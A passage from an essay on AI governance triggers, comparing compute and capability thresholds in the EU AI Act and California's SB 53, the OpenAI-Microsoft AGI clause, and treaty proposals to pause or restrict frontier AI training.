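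The proposed indicator is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. If the model gives each correct next word a typical probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Perplexity avoids one weakness of benchmarks, which stop measuring progress once a model can do all their tasks. But companies would have to use the same passages, keep them out of training data and allow for differences in how models divide words. Perplexity could also miss the danger that prompted the proposal, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

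## AI triggers in laws, contracts and treaty proposals

Legislators have so far preferred a cruder indicator than perplexity, training compute, which a developer can estimate before training a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

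6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold in European Union law and well under half of California's.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Decider | The European Commission, after the developer notifies it | The developer, which the state's Attorney General can sue |
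| Consequence | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Published reports on models, incident reports and, for large developers, a published safety framework |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The state legislature |

### The European presumption

The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that depends on what a model can do. Compute only creates a presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out what happens next:

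1. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk.
3. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the category.

The argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Mistakes in either direction can therefore be corrected, and the compute figure mainly determines who has to argue first.

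The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. A week before that date, EU legislators postponed other parts of the Act but left this part on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

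### Why a compute threshold drifts

Developers keep getting the same performance from less training compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. In early 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency improves fourfold each year, which is a halving every six months and falls within that range. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023. The table shows how much compute would match a 10²⁵ FLOP model after three years of such progress.

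| Halving time | Reduction over three years | Compute for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 147-fold | 6.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| 8 months | 23-fold | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 14 months | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

On the middle estimate, a developer could now build the kind of model the drafters had in mind with a twentieth of the threshold compute. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's output, or let a model reason for longer when it answers. In these cases, the model's own training compute may not reflect much of the resulting ability.

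More developers can now afford to train models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. GPT-4 was the first model to pass it, and about 30 had done so by 2025, according to *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the industry expected tens more within months.

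These changes call for opposite corrections. The Commission would have to lower the threshold about twentyfold to keep covering the abilities of 2023, but raise it to cover only the most advanced models of the day. The Act gives some support to both. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. But a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya tells the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements, which would normally mean lowering it.

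France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which needs no new law, although the European Parliament or the member states can block it. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By late July, the threshold in the official text was still 10²⁵; as with the Voting Rights Act, the power to make an update had not been enough to produce one.

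### California's threshold and the experts' advice

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025, three months before he signed a later bill, SB 53. It compared possible indicators on practical grounds and recommended using compute, if at all, as a simple first filter to find models that deserve closer attention.

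| Indicator | When it becomes known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Predicts risk poorly |
| Test results | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Number of users | After release | Developers of freely downloadable models may not know it |

The third point was whether an outsider can check the figure. Compute is harder to check than its reputation suggests, because a regulator would need to monitor the data centres. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. Under SB 53, the developer makes the initial decision.

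They also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, since a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. SB 53 still exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from publishing a safety framework, however capable their models are. This spares small companies some paperwork, but their models could be just as dangerous as those of larger companies.

The academics' most important advice was to make the indicator replaceable, as well as its threshold. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, thought that legislators would leave out provisions for updating unless someone insisted on them. SB 1047 had none apart from an adjustment for inflation. They suggested regular reviews by a competent body and a clause stating the law's purpose, so that an agency could not apply a law about extreme risks to ordinary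 chatbots. SB 53 adopts part of this advice. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. This restriction guards against agency overreach but will probably make updates slower than in Europe.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) makes a more basic criticism, arguing that compute is a poor guide to whether a system can serve as a weapon. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. This objection is stronger against American export controls on chips, which are meant to limit military uses, than against laws about general-purpose models. The paper also argues that when a law doesn't say exactly what harm its threshold is meant to prevent, politicians can move the threshold for unrelated reasons. That objection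 applies equally to export controls and general-purpose laws. The US Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would rescind a compute-based export rule it had issued less than four months earlier, citing the burden on industry and diplomatic relations.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft tied a commercial contract to a much vaguer condition. OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft, which first invested in OpenAI in 2019, received a licence that covered only technology short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so it could end Microsoft's rights without an agreed test. Press reports in December 2024 said that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, a system able to generate about $100 billion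 in profit. That test is easier to check, but a company could meet it with products that fall well short of AGI.

The companies changed the terms in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The companies also reduced what depended on the declaration.

| Microsoft's right | When it would end under the October 2025 terms |
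|---|---|
| Using OpenAI's models and products | 2032, with or without AGI |
| Using OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
| Receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |

The first change addressed OpenAI's conflict of interest, and the second reduced it. Under the old terms, a declaration could have ended Microsoft's access to the models on which it had built its products. In Powell's analysis, sudden shifts of this kind make bargains break down. The fixed dates also prevented a long dispute about AGI from extending the research rights indefinitely.

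A lot of money still depended on the panel. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, each year of delay in verifying AGI would be worth $10 billion to Microsoft. In their announcement, the companies did not say who would choose the experts or what test the experts would apply. Both questions would be much harder to settle after OpenAI had declared AGI.

### Four proposals for governments

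Four proposals would restrict the training of AI models, while the duties in these laws and the rights in this contract would not stop a developer from training a dangerous one.

| Proposal | Indicator | Decider | Consequence when the condition is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training compute, then audits | Public AI safety institutes | Development of the model pauses |
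| Forethought's convention | Benchmarks, investment and economic data, as guidelines | A panel of experts | A one-month pause and an international convention |
| MIRI's agreement | Progress in making AI safe and controlling its misuse | The United States and China | Limits on training end |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | None named | A ban ends |

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* (2024). Countries including the United States and China would agree to halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would decide what counted as too close. One reader complained that this left the crucial detail for others to work out.

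*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that the institutes set a compute threshold and audit every model above it during development. It does not specify the threshold. The earlier proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a gap equal to about nine years of algorithmic progress if the compute needed halves every eight months.

The treaty would also need to specify whether training continues when an institute can't tell if a model poses an unacceptable risk. Under the proposed audit rule, the institutes "should be convinced" that it doesn't, but states must pause development if the institutes determine that it does. An institute could easily be in neither position, as OpenAI was in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

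The 2024 proposal would have put the burden of proof on developers, who could continue with a general model if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent (1 in 50,000) a year. Experience alone could never show this, because an inspector would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was that low. A developer would have to rely on a safety case, and the institute would have to judge whether the argument was good enough.

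Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched a plan for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological change. A panel of leading experts would announce that the explosion had begun, guided by technical benchmarks, AI investment and economic statistics. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month after the announcement. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on issues such as new weapons, space resources and the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

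This is close to a referendum-style trigger, because it leads to a negotiation whose result is still open. The panel's finding only has to be good enough to justify a month's delay. The plan also turns a gradual change into a sudden political event, on the theory that politicians and the public will respond more readily to an announcement than to another rise in a graph.

### Restraint until a condition is met

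*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, would impose limits as soon as the agreement took effect. Signatories would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and a technical body would monitor chips and update the thresholds.

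MIRI's plan deals with drift by restricting the research that causes it. Without that restriction, if the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months, a training run at the limit could achieve in about 27 months what takes ten times as much compute today. The head of the technical body could also change a key threshold in an emergency, but would need the council's approval to keep the change beyond 30 days.

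The limits would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave open the exact conditions for lifting them, but suggest a track record of years of success in solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the field's methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

The Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories, who include Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement names no body to decide when either exists, which is partly why the signatories could agree on it. A government turning it into law would have to choose a survey question, a group of scientists and a percentage. By almost any definition, scientists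 were far from a consensus on safety in a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Most of the commitments in earlier sections leave things as they are until somebody shows that the condition holds. MIRI's agreement and the Statement instead make restraint the default until the condition is met. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear or the decider is slow. Restraint then continues through a deadlock because it is the existing rule, just as the Swiss levy rose under its existing rule without a new vote.

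A release condition needs evidence that people can gather while the restriction still applies. Under the Voting Rights Act, a county could earn its release through ten years of good conduct under federal supervision. It is less clear that AI researchers could gather such evidence. They could test alignment methods on the smaller models that MIRI's agreement permits, but methods that work on those might fail on a superintelligent system, which the agreement bans. The ban would never end if scientists insisted on testing such a system first, so lifting it would mean accepting indirect evidence and some of the risk that the ban was meant to avoid.

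One government could also block the lifting of restrictions for its own advantage. MIRI's version limits this veto by letting a country withdraw with twelve months' notice, so the United States could keep the restrictions in force only as long as China preferred them to leaving, and vice versa. But the right to withdraw also weakens the restrictions. During the notice period, the other parties may act to ensure that the departing country cannot build superintelligence, and that country must cooperate. It would have little reason to cooperate if it was leaving in order to build superintelligence.

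### The leader's incentive to defect

The country or company that is ahead when a condition is met has the most to lose by stopping, which is another instance of Fearon's commitment problem.

Supporters of a short pause reply that the leader would lose little. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the United States was about six months ahead of the nearest Chinese company, so a one-month pause would use up a sixth of its lead. In return, it would face less risk that a frightened rival would steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack. That trade is reasonable with a six-month lead but poor with a six-week one. The argument also covers only the pause, and the treaties drafted during that month would have to restrain a country that might soon be far more powerful than the others.

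Early restrictions have an advantage because the parties would accept them before anyone had gained that power. They also need less trust if each side can check the other. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the supply chain for them passes through a few companies. MIRI proposes moving any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities. Scholefield and colleagues also consider trade a promising incentive, since non-members could lose access to members' markets. None of this would help if the leading country refused to sign, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

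### A crossing too fast for the procedure

Suppose a panel needs three months to review the evidence and decide. An indicator that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 1.7 in that time. If AI-driven research cut the doubling time to one month, the indicator would grow eightfold, and the situation the delegates met to discuss would already have passed. Forethought's plan assumes that the change takes several months or a few years. For a faster change, governments could agree in advance to start the pause automatically.

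Another answer is to set the threshold by the time remaining before the danger. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did this by limiting uranium enrichment so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb, which gave other governments time to notice and respond. If an AI indicator doubles every four months, a threshold at an eighth of the dangerous level would give a year's warning. If the doubling time might fall to two months, the threshold would need to be a sixty-fourth of that level. Unlike enriched uranium, better AI helps to produce the next improvement, so negotiators should expect the warning time to shrink.

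Limits on compute have a practical advantage over capability tests because an inspector can refuse permission before training starts. If a restraint stays in force until a condition is met, a slow procedure only prolongs the restraint.

### A benchmark met without the feared change

Models have reached the top of several benchmarks without the upheaval some people expected. A pause triggered by a test score could therefore begin when nothing dangerous was happening, and a government that had paused once for no good reason might refuse to pause again. Officials waiting for a dramatic threshold could also neglect harms that build up gradually below it.

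Forethought proposes treating benchmarks as guidelines and letting experts decide. The experts would have the same kind of discretion as a Northern Ireland Secretary judging whether a majority is likely, and would face similar pressure. Righetti, a researcher whose proposal Scholefield and colleagues describe, would instead start from the evidence that would persuade a sceptical politician and design the test to produce it. For biological weapons, that would mean a controlled trial with amateurs instead of a quiz. Such trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators could run them only for a few dangers, after cheaper tests had given a warning.

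The panel should be willing to call a one-month pause early, because a needless one only delays the developers by a month. But ending a ban on superintelligence too soon might be impossible to undo. MIRI suggests a track record lasting years, which works as a persistence requirement for ending the ban. The Statement on Superintelligence has no such requirement, so a consensus that formed after one impressive result would satisfy its wording.
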